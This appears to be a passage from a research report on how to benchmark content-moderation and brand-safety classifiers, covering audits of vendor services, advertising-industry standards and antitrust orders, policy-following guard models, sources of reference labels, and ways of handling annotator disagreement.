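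Mistral's service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, and Perspective gave them 0.51. The gap between services was wider for some groups than for others. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 at Mistral and 0.42 at OpenAI, while the same phrases about Christians averaged 0.97 at Mistral and 0.81 at OpenAI.

Scores from different systems are hard to compare, however. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags text above a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so the average scores do not show how often the two services made different decisions. Comparing one service's scores for different groups is more informative. OpenAI's service scored identical abuse almost twice as high when it targeted Christians as when it targeted "woke people". This could be a bias or a policy, since many definitions of hate speech protect religions but not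 political views.

Fasching and Lelkes wrote the sentences to be hateful or positive, so they did not ask people to label them. This makes the labels debatable for sentences that praise hateful groups. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count Mistral's scores as false alarms, but many moderators would want to remove praise for the Klan. The systems also disagreed about positive sentences that contained slurs. When the slurs were anti-Black, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores below 0.15. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human judgements.

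Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested services from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw and Clarifai on Jigsaw comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and on 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They measured bias by comparing how often a service flagged comments about the majority group with how often it flagged comments about everyone else, for each topic. They had human labels but did not use them in this measure. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, at 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

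Such a gap may be justified if the comments about one group contain more abuse. A service can also have no gap and still be useless. Achara and Chhabra used a program that flagged comments at random as their standard of perfect fairness. Google's service came close to that standard, but it also flagged far more comments than the others, and a service that flags nearly everything treats all groups alike. On data that overlaps with Achara and Chhabra's, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of harmless comments.

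### Borrowed labels, chosen thresholds and old versions

These datasets were mostly built to train or study classifiers, and they define harm in different ways. Civil Comments labels toxicity, which includes rudeness, and SBIC labels offensiveness. A service that uses a narrower definition of hate will appear to miss more. Hartmann and colleagues used only items on which at least three annotators had agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the most debatable posts, so error rates on real traffic could well be higher. All the audits described here cover only English.

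Customers may also use different thresholds from the auditors. Achara and Chhabra flagged a comment if any score reached 0.5, except for OpenAI, where they used the service's own verdict. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, as Jigsaw recommends for Perspective, the gaps between groups shrank for Perspective but grew for Google.

A threshold that gives a classifier its best overall score can still work very badly for one group. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026), which repeated an earlier study, set each classifier's threshold to maximise its F1 score. At that setting, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful items about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. A typical false alarm from the classifiers tested was a statement by someone who was glad to be gay. The problem had not appeared in the earlier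 study, and Becker, Jongen and colleagues attribute it to their thresholds.

The same re-test suggests that OpenAI's upgrade to its current moderation model did little for overall accuracy. The re-test's main dataset contains about 7,800 statements about 34 groups, written by language models and labelled by people. On these statements, the current model and the one it replaced both had an F1 score of 83.8, and Perspective had 81.9. On posts written by people, the current model scored only 52.0 and Perspective 48.4. The re-test used different data from the 2024 audit, so it cannot show whether the earlier error rates still apply.

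Repeating the 2024 audit would be slow and expensive. Hartmann told the Weizenbaum Institute in *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025) that it had taken more than a year, and several of the services charge for every query. The vendors could run such tests themselves, but most publish little about their services' error rates or treatment of different groups. Google does warn customers in its documentation about its moderation scores, saying "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

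## Whose definition of harmful or unsuitable should the benchmark use?

A news photograph of a soldier killed in battle can have three correct labels. A social platform may allow it because it is newsworthy. A toy company will not want to advertise beside it. A guard model has no reason to flag it, because nobody has asked a chatbot for help with anything harmful. If a benchmark recorded only the toy company's label, it would count a miss against a moderation service that correctly allowed the photograph.

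The designers of a benchmark could write one policy and judge every product by it, match up the categories that products already use, or label each item under several written policies and tell the classifier which one to apply. The last option is the most expensive, but it is the only one that separates a product's mistakes from differences in policy.

### How much a mismatched policy costs

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares versions of the mid-sized model with and without its "controversial" label, which marks items on which reasonable policies differ. Without the label, the model had F1 scores of 71.1 on ToxicChat, 70.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, and with controversial items counted in whichever way scored higher on each dataset, the scores were 80.9, 80.2 and 90.9. The team chose the setting after seeing the results, which inflates the gain, but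 up to ten F1 points of apparent error may have been a difference in policy.

The problem is worse for prompts than for replies. Switching the largest version between its strict and loose modes changed its scores by as much as 15 points on English prompts, but by no more than about 6 on English replies. The Qwen Team suspects that some dataset makers want to block risky questions, while others let them through and trust the chatbot to answer safely.

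A category that only one vendor recognises can make competing classifiers look ineffective. Qwen3Guard's policy prohibits "politically sensitive" falsehoods about governments, history and public figures, and its developers built a Chinese test set of 1,412 prompts for this category. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in strict mode, while seven competing models scored between 5.7 and 48.3. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored about 76. Llama Guard 3, which was not designed to catch political falsehoods of this kind, scored 19.8 here but 70.3 on a Chinese translation of a more general safety dataset, so language explains little of the gap.

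Brand-safety tools must also recognise subjects that toxicity datasets leave out. Korotkova and Chung (2023), in *Beyond Toxic*, trained a small language model on each of three toxicity datasets and tested the models on 37,352 English captions from a social video platform. Annotators had labelled the captions using GARM's categories, which include crime, drugs and spam. The models' F1 scores were 0.67 to 0.995 on data like their training data, but 0.14 to 0.25 on the captions, lower than the score of about 0.30 that flagging every caption would have achieved.

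Missing categories were only part of the problem. In a test where the only unsuitable captions were those with hate speech or obscenity, which toxicity datasets do cover, Korotkova and Chung found that the best F1 score rose only to 0.28, although the smaller share of unsuitable captions also made a high F1 harder to reach. Short captions full of hashtags look little like the comments the models were trained on. One caption marked unsuitable was mostly a list of characters from *Danganronpa*, a series of murder-mystery games. Current models would do better, but a good score on toxicity data is still weak evidence that a brand-safety tool can recognise a page about drugs.

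### One common policy

From 2020 to 2024, advertisers had something close to a common policy in GARM's framework. It divided sensitive content into categories and set a floor for each, below which no advertisement should appear. Above the floor, it defined high, medium and low risk, and each advertiser chose how much risk to accept. For terrorism, the floor excluded the promotion of graphic terrorist activity. In 2022 GARM added misinformation, which it defined as "verifiably false or willfully misleading content" directly connected to harm.

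Such definitions let companies make claims that buyers could interpret. When Google described YouTube as 99% brand safe, it meant safe by GARM's floor, and it said its own policy "closely" matched the floor's categories. But GARM's framework had standardised the industry's vocabulary more than its ratings. Just after GARM closed, the vendors that Smith and colleagues studied still used very different sets of categories.

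Some of GARM's vocabulary is still in use. In its *Brand Suitability Controls*, the European publisher DPG Media sorts its own articles into 12 categories and uses GARM's low and medium risk levels. But nobody maintains GARM's definitions, and US regulators have made it risky for advertising agencies to write new ones together.

### The legal fight over shared standards

On 6 August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which ran GARM, accusing it and several large companies of organising an illegal boycott. The WFA closed GARM two days later. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit because X had not shown any harm under antitrust law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). The WFA nevertheless agreed in a July settlement not to revive GARM or start anything similar, as Engadget's *X and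 an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* reports.

Regulators had more success. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states sued the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which agreed to settle the same day. The complaint alleged that the six biggest agencies had colluded since 2018 to impose common brand-safety standards instead of competing to offer better ones. Omnicom and IPG had already accepted a similar order when they merged. The FTC has since settled with Havas, the last of the six, and a court has approved that order too.

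The wording of these orders is narrower than the FTC's description of them as a ban on agreements that set common brand-safety standards. The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) forbids WPP from agreeing with rival agencies to restrict business with publishers over their news or their political and social commentary. It also bars WPP from directing clients' money based on a publisher's political viewpoint, labels such as "misinformation", or journalistic standards set by an outside body. An advertiser can still request a list based on any of these, but WPP may not offer that list to another client. The order lasts ten years, and WPP admitted no wrongdoing.

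The order binds an advertising agency and concerns where advertising money goes, so it does not forbid a benchmark. Researchers who measured how often a vendor misapplied a written definition of graphic violence would not be directing any spending. Agencies that jointly adopted the benchmark's policy for news sites would run a much greater risk.

The law may also change. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, wants to stop the FTC from enforcing a condition of the Omnicom-IPG merger. Its lawyer argued to appeals judges in October that the First Amendment restrains governments and protects private speakers, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

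### Do common standards suppress lawful outlets?

The FTC is concerned that an agreed floor can cut a lawful publisher off from much of the market at once. The six agencies handled about 52% of US media billings in 2023, according to the complaint, which the trade publication PPC Land summarises. The complaint also alleges that GARM's leader proposed the words "willfully misleading" in 2021 and gave the conservative site Breitbart as an example of what they should cover. Those words are in the final definition. The FTC says conservative publishers' advertising sales fell sharply at about the time GARM introduced the category.

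No court has tested these allegations, because the agencies settled, and the timing alone does not prove that the definition caused the fall. The objection to the wording is still serious, because two honest annotators could easily disagree about whether a partisan article is "willfully misleading". Under a common policy, their answer would affect the outlet's income from many advertisers.

Smith and colleagues take the opposite view and want a common framework with concrete examples for each risk level, regular outside audits and a way for publishers to appeal. An advertiser can avoid conflicting ratings by using a single vendor, but a publisher cannot, because its advertisers choose the vendors. Without a written standard, a publisher also can't show that a rating is wrong, because the vendor can always reply that its own definition covers the page. These problems affect conservative publishers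 in the same way as other publishers.

The FTC objects to companies acting together, which measuring errors does not require. A benchmark could include a policy against flagging articles for their political opinions. Its designers could then collect articles from conservative and progressive outlets, remove any that break the policy for other reasons, and compare the false-alarm rates between the two groups. This would test for political bias without requiring a definition of misinformation.

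The orders also strengthen the case for using more than one policy. In its critique *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge predicts that advertisers will have to do more of the research for their own lists. If each advertiser sets its own limits, a benchmark with one policy will suit few of them.

### Matching the vendors' categories

Designers could use the categories that products already share instead of writing their own policy. The table shows how much overlap Smith and colleagues found when they paired the brand-safety vendors' categories.

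| Vendor | Categories | Matched with at least one other vendor | Categories with risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| IAS | 29 | 12 | 18 |

Only terrorism and crime could be compared across all three vendors. Hate speech could not be compared because DoubleVerify combines it with cyberbullying. The 17 IAS categories without a match include politics, protests, pollution and infectious diseases, so a benchmark built this way would not test whether IAS flags too much ordinary reporting on those subjects.

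Merging categories makes some comparisons possible but less precise. IAS has one category for death, injury and military conflict, so Smith and colleagues combined two of Oracle's categories to match it. An article about a new fighter jet and a report of a fatal car crash can then count as the same kind of content. The comparison also leaves out risk levels, since Oracle has none.

Two categories with the same name may have different definitions. GARM tried to address a similar problem with a template on which platforms and vendors could disclose what content each of their tiers included (WFA, *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents*, 2023). Disclosure was voluntary, and the companies described their own products. A looser mapping would keep more categories but count more differences in definition as errors.

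### Giving the classifier the policy

Some newer classifiers read a written policy along with the item and apply it. The operator writes what to flag and what to allow, and can edit that text without retraining the model. Under this design, the war photograph would have three reference labels, one for each policy, and a classifier would have to give the right answer under each.

OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. For its *Technical Report* (2025), the company gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's answers matched the reference labels under all of them. It also tested the models on two public datasets, with one set of instructions for each dataset.

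| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The best open model therefore got fewer than half of the items entirely right. Its accuracy on individual policies is higher, because one wrong answer makes the whole item count as wrong. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. If there were ten, and mistakes under different policies were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% correct answers per policy. The 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model on which the larger safeguard model is based, would correspond to about 89%. The large gap between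 the two models may come from a small difference in accuracy per policy that the scoring rule magnifies.

The all-or-nothing score also does not show whether the models missed harmful content or raised false alarms, so a public benchmark should report both error rates for each policy. Outsiders cannot calculate these rates from OpenAI's results, because the test set is internal. The tested models date from 2025, and their successors would probably do better.

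OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy to classify content, can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, and is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. OpenAI itself uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its Safety Reasoner should examine.

Scores are harder to interpret when the policy and the labels come from different people. The more recent *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis published in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, tested guard models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The company wrote a broad safety policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on all three datasets, whose creators had labelled them under other definitions. When the model's answer differed from the label, the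 model might have misread the policy, or the policy and the label might have disagreed, and readers cannot tell which from the scores.

The instructions also varied between models. Artificial Analysis told IBM's Granite Guardian to flag jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, but the policy it gave gpt-oss-safeguard did not mention them. The two models could therefore treat the same prompt differently while both following their instructions. Many of the other models received no added policy and applied the definitions their makers had built in. Artificial Analysis says the comparison falls short of a full benchmark, and future benchmarks should test whether a model can follow a policy it receives at run time.

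A test of whether a classifier follows the policy it is given needs items on which policies differ. Suppose a toy company's policy and a news platform's policy agree on 90 of 100 items. A classifier that always applied the toy company's rules would score 90% under the platform's policy, but zero on the ten items where the policies differ. Designers should therefore include many such items and report scores on them separately.

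Many products cannot take part in this way because their categories are fixed. Their vendors could instead declare, before seeing any items, which categories and risk levels count as a flag under each of the benchmark's policies. For example, IAS might count any risk level for death, injury and military conflict under the toy company's policy, but only "high" under a news advertiser's. If no combination of settings comes close to a policy, the vendor could say so and leave that policy out. Buyers would then know that the product does not offer what they need.

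## Where should the reference labels come from, and what record must go with them?

Even with a precise policy, a labeller has to decide whether a particular article or post breaks it. The labeller could be a crowd worker hired online, a trained professional reviewer, a member of a group the content concerns, or an AI model. The costs below are rough because they come from different tasks.

| Source | Approximate cost | Known errors | Independence from the products |
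|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 11 to 15 cents per comment, per worker | Labels vary with workers' politics and background | High, unless workers consult an AI model |
| Professional reviewers | 65 cents per short video | Reviewers trained on one company's policy share its blind spots | Low if a vendor employs or trains them |
| Members of the groups concerned | Crowd rate plus recruitment | Small panels may not represent the group | High |
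| AI models | 0.1 cents per text, 2 to 31 cents per short video | Accuracy varies by subject and by group | Low if a product uses the same or a related model |

The evidence favours human labels from people who don't work for the vendors, with AI models helping to find items and suspicious labels.

### Human labellers

Crowd labels are affordable even with several workers per item. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had students relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments for *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*. Each student took 1.5 to 2 hours to label about 200 comments. At that pace and $15 an hour, five labels for each of 10,000 comments would cost roughly $5,600 to $7,500.

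In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) paid 34 American crowd workers that hourly rate to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Three workers judged each post for hate speech, conspiracy theories and three other categories. All 34 had long records of approved work, but even the best sets of annotations had an average alpha of only 0.62. The workers' political views affected their labels, and the panel was not a cross-section of the public, since 24 of the 34 were men and none was under 25.

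Professional reviewers don't necessarily cost more than crowd workers. For Levi and colleagues, human review cost 65 cents per video, about the price of five crowd labels for a comment. The bigger problem is that the reviewers' labels may not be independent of the classifier. YouTube's 99% "brand safe" figure is based on trained raters' judgements, and Google says raters' reviews of millions of videos also train the classifier. If the raters misread part of the policy, the classifier will learn their mistake and the measurement won't reveal it.

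Moderators' past decisions are easy to reuse, but they were made for another purpose. The *New York Times* gave Jigsaw, Perspective API's developer, 16 million comments with its moderators' decisions. A former *Times* editor told Rieder and Skop (*The fabrics of machine moderation*, 2021) that the moderators would have used finer categories had they known their decisions would be reused. Platforms' decisions also contain errors. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and a third settled their disagreements. In their labels, only 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated were unsafe. A German dataset, *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, publishes moderators' decisions beside crowd labels, so users can see where the two differ.

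Members of a targeted group may recognise a veiled insult or a reclaimed slur that others misread. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The choice of panel therefore changes the labels, though this doesn't prove that these groups' labels are more accurate. Benchmark developers could ask group members to label only the items about their group, since members are harder to recruit and the work exposes them to abuse aimed at them.

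### How closely do AI labels match human ones?

Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 16,524 texts for their study, and they list a cost of $15 for using it. They also ran it on the original HateBench dataset, which people had already labelled, and it matched 86.4% of the human labels. It labelled 748 harmless statements as hateful, about 18% of all the harmless ones, and 270 hateful statements as harmless.

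The model's F1 score was 0.75 for statements about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people, but 0.96 for those about Christians. If an auditor used its labels as the reference and found more apparent errors for one group, they could not tell whether the errors came from the product or the reference. The model's overall F1 score was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.864 of the best classifier in the original study, and an auditor cannot tell which product is better by using a reference that makes as many mistakes as the products.

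Becker and colleagues accept some noise in their labels because AI let them label far more text. A larger dataset reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a tendency to label harmless statements as hateful.

Other recent comparisons give mixed results:

- For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's safety labels on 3,000 chatbot outputs, mostly in South Asian languages. Agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Many of the differences were borderline cases.
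- For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), researchers took the majority vote of three models. It agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.
- Wang and colleagues found that AI models caught 68% of the posts that people had labelled as satire and 90% of those labelled as speculation. The best combinations of models had an average alpha of 0.70, higher than the human workers' 0.62.
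- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models judged explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

As with the brand-safety vendors, agreement among the models doesn't show that they are right. Several of the models in these studies are old, and current ones would probably match human labels more often. But using better models doesn't make the labels independent of the products being audited. Many guard models are built on general-purpose language models, and a product would have an advantage if a closely related model had produced the reference labels.

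AI can help choose which posts to label without supplying the reference labels. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used GPT-5 to pick out posts likely to contain rare kinds of hostility, and two trained people then labelled them without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. This saves annotators from reading thousands of irrelevant posts. But hostile posts the model misses may never reach the annotators, so a benchmark should also include a random sample of posts.

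### Why a few wrong labels matter when harm is rare

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and annotators mislabel 1% of the 9,900 benign ones as harmful. The benchmark then has 199 items labelled harmful, 99 of them wrongly. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 truly harmful items, so its measured miss rate would be 99/199, or about 50%.

The same 1% error rate would matter little in a balanced benchmark. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign items, 50 benign items would be wrongly labelled harmful, and the perfect classifier's measured miss rate would be about 1%. Mislabelling 1% of the harmful items in the first benchmark would affect only one item.

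Harm is often this rare in practice. In the Bluesky study, only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were unsafe. An agreement rate of 94% on a balanced sample can therefore be misleading. If the labeller erred equally often on harmful and harmless items, it would produce 594 false "harmful" labels and 94 correct ones on the 10,000 items. Label error rates can also be higher than 1%. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that label errors averaged at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

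A second, careful review of every item labelled harmful would remove most of the false positives. In the example, only 199 items would need rechecking. Harmful items that annotators labelled benign are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of others. AI models can suggest which labels to check, but they are not enough on their own. In the image-recognition study *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

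Wrong labels do not always change which product comes first. In that study, accepting the judges' suggested answers raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but such corrections changed rankings less than accuracy. But on another image benchmark, *RePOPE* (2025) reports that some of the models with the best F1 scores fell to the bottom after the labels were corrected. Labelling mistakes that affect every product equally lower all the scores, while a product that makes the same mistakes as the labellers rises in rank.

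### Perspective API: when a classifier supplies the labels

Google's Perspective API shows what can happen when a classifier provides the reference. It has scored text for "toxicity" since 2017 and became the standard tool for researchers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. (Hartmann also led the 2024 audit of moderation services.) Its scores entered the development of language models at three points:

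1. Researchers used the scores to label datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text.
2. Developers, including Google, removed text that Perspective flagged from the data used to train language models.
3. Researchers used Perspective to grade models built from those labels and that filtered text.

In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a dataset inherits that mistake as a label, a classifier trained on it learns to flag the sentence. An evaluation against Perspective's scores then counts the mistake as correct and penalizes a better classifier that lets the sentence through. Filtering text with Perspective also removes harmless statements by gay people, so a language model trained on the rest learns from fewer of them, and Perspective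 cannot detect what is missing. Only labels that don't derive from Perspective would expose the error. Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much error this circular use of Perspective added in total, so their case rests on documented uses and known biases.

Perspective's human labels were also a problem, because the annotators' instructions didn't match the public definition of toxicity. Under that definition, a comment is toxic only if it is rude or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". The instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, cover a comment that is rude "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone leave. A rude joke that would drive nobody away therefore counts as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Users who relied on the definition were measuring something different from what they thought.

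At least ten crowd workers rated each comment without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their answers into a single label. Jigsaw did not document who the workers were. According to Hartmann and colleagues, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Perspective's bias against African-American English and LGBTQ+ content came from the workers, their instructions or the choice of texts. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw released individual annotations for one public dataset, Civil Comments, so keeping and sharing such records was feasible.

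Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling users about every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after its release. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. They report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, as do Hartmann and colleagues, but the published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply 46%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of language models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd of 37, although its outputs had not changed.

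Soon nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets and published them. They recorded the time of each query because Perspective does not reveal which version of the model produced a score. Future researchers can use the archive as a fixed point of comparison, but they cannot use it to recover the scores of earlier versions or determine which scores were right. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible. They also propose ten requirements for a successor, including that no tool should both label training data and grade the resulting models.

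### The record for each item

Many of these problems would have been easier to find if each label had come with a record of its origin. The table shows such a record, with invented entries, for the earlier example of a newspaper report on a fatal shooting.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | Newspaper website, published 3 March 2026, collected 4 March |
| Context shown | Headline, full text and main photograph, without reader comments |
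| Instructions | News advertiser's policy, version 1.2, with the full text and examples the annotators saw |
| Annotators' relevant background | Five people, with country, first language, age range, political leaning and training in the policy |
| Individual labels | Medium, medium, medium, low, high |
| Adjudication | Senior reviewer chose medium and wrote down the reason |
| Use of AI | A named model and version selected the article, using a stored prompt; annotators did not see its output |
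| Later corrections | Changed to low on 12 June after an appeal by the publisher; the old label and the reason remain on file |

The context annotators see can change their labels. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, annotators judged more comments toxic when they could see the surrounding conversation. If a moderation service receives only the comment, an audit should not penalize it for missing something that only the annotators could see.

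Individual labels help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Pachinger and colleagues read 60 comments that three annotators had called toxic and two had not. They found a subjective element in 46, but seven were clear insults or incitement, so the two dissenters had probably made a mistake. A single merged label would have hidden both the disputes and the mistakes. Users can reconsider how to turn conflicting labels into a score only if the benchmark keeps each annotator's original answers. The fields describing annotators' backgrounds should be broad enough that nobody can identify an annotator.

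Corrections need a version history because other datasets copy the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to older datasets, from which later benchmarks had copied the labels unchanged. The researchers used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious labels, and 81% of the flagged items proved mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A version history would let anyone who had copied a faulty label find the correction, and would let an auditor recalculate old results.

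Vendors' private datasets usually lack this kind of public record. HUMAN Security's *Brand Safety Done Right*, a product page, advertises a benchmark of more than 400,000 web pages "personally reviewed and labeled by our experts". The page calls this "ground truth" but gives no policy, error rates or sample of the labels. The labels may be excellent, but a buyer cannot check whether the experts agreed with each other or whether they saw the classifier's answer first. The company could address much of this by publishing full records for a random sample of 1,000 pages and keeping the rest private.

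## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Annotators may disagree about a post because one of them made a mistake, the instructions were vague, nobody could see who was speaking, or they have different ideas of what is harmful. Benchmark designers can correct mistakes, rewrite instructions and supply context. If annotators still disagree after that, more labelling will not produce a single right answer, and the designers have to decide whose judgement counts.

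### Finding the cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | The same person answers differently the second time, or fails an obvious test question | Relabel the item and drop careless annotators |
| Vague instructions | Disputes cluster around one rule and shrink when someone rewrites it | Clarify the policy and relabel |
| Missing context | Annotators change their answers when they see the thread or learn who is speaking | Show the context, provided the classifier also receives it |
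| Different values or experience | Annotators understand the rule, repeat their answers and give reasons for them | Keep every vote and decide in advance whose judgement counts |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and divide its error into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + momentary slip

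The same person has to label the same item twice to separate slips from stable tendencies. If an annotator flags a post on Monday and accepts it on Friday, one of the answers was probably a slip. If she flags it both times and a colleague accepts it both times, the difference between them is stable. Repetition does not show the cause of a stable difference, which could be expertise, ideology, a misreading of the policy or disagreement with it.

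Asking annotators to explain their labels can help distinguish mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr, for which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, explained each label, and then assessed whether each explanation was valid. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator later rejects her own explanation for it, but both readings are probably legitimate if colleagues who chose a different label accept the explanation.

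Annotator error seems to explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments and could see the conversation around them. Many of their apparent disagreements turned out to be defensible alternative readings.

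It is harder to tell whether annotators disagree because the instructions are vague or because their values differ. HateXplain, one of the datasets in the 2024 audit of moderation services, sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreements in HateXplain were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. The definitions may have been poor, or people may draw the line in different places. Designers could find out by giving half of the annotators a clearer definition and comparing the level of agreement within each half. They should test the boundary between low and medium risk in brand safety the same way.

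Supplying context does not always settle a dispute either. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives reclaimed slurs as an example of missing context, since they may be hateful or friendly depending on who wrote them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators whether they would report posts containing slurs against their own communities (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women) if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Alpha was only 0.18 for authors inside the group and 0.15 for authors outside it. Interviews suggested that the annotators' personal histories with the words explained some of the variation.

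### Asking for opinions or applying a policy

Dataset designers have to choose whether annotators should report their own beliefs or all apply one written belief. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls the first approach descriptive labelling and the second prescriptive labelling. Disagreement is part of the result in descriptive labelling, but in prescriptive labelling it points to a mistake or a gap in the policy.

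A benchmark that tests products against a written policy mostly needs prescriptive labels. An annotator who thinks advertisers should support war reporting must still label a battlefield photograph as unsuitable if a toy company's policy excludes it. But some policies prohibit content that "demeans" or "intimidates" a group. Applying those words requires a judgement about how the content affects people, so the opinions of the group's members are evidence about whether it breaks the policy.

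### One post, three kinds of label

Suppose ten annotators judge a post about a minority group. All three who belong to the group flag it as harmful, as does one of the other seven. A classifier that flags posts with a harm score of at least 0.5 gives this one 0.2 and does not flag it.

Under majority labeling, the reference label is "acceptable" because six of the ten annotators accepted the post. The classifier's error is 0 if its decision matches this label and 1 if it does not. Here the classifier also accepted the post, so its error is 0, although every annotator in the targeted group objected.

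**Soft label.** The reference is the full split, 0.4 harmful and 0.6 acceptable. The Manhattan distance, for which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the formula, adds up the gaps between the classifier's scores and the annotators' shares. If p is the classifier's score for harm and q is the share of annotators who flagged the post:

distance = |p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| = |0.2 − 0.4| + |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.4

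The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for complete opposition. Cross-entropy, an older measure, penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

cross-entropy = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] = −[0.4 ln 0.2 + 0.6 ln 0.8] ≈ 0.78

Each group has its own soft label, and the distance formula stays the same. The distance is 0.11 outside the group, where q is 1/7, and 1.6 inside it, where q is 1.

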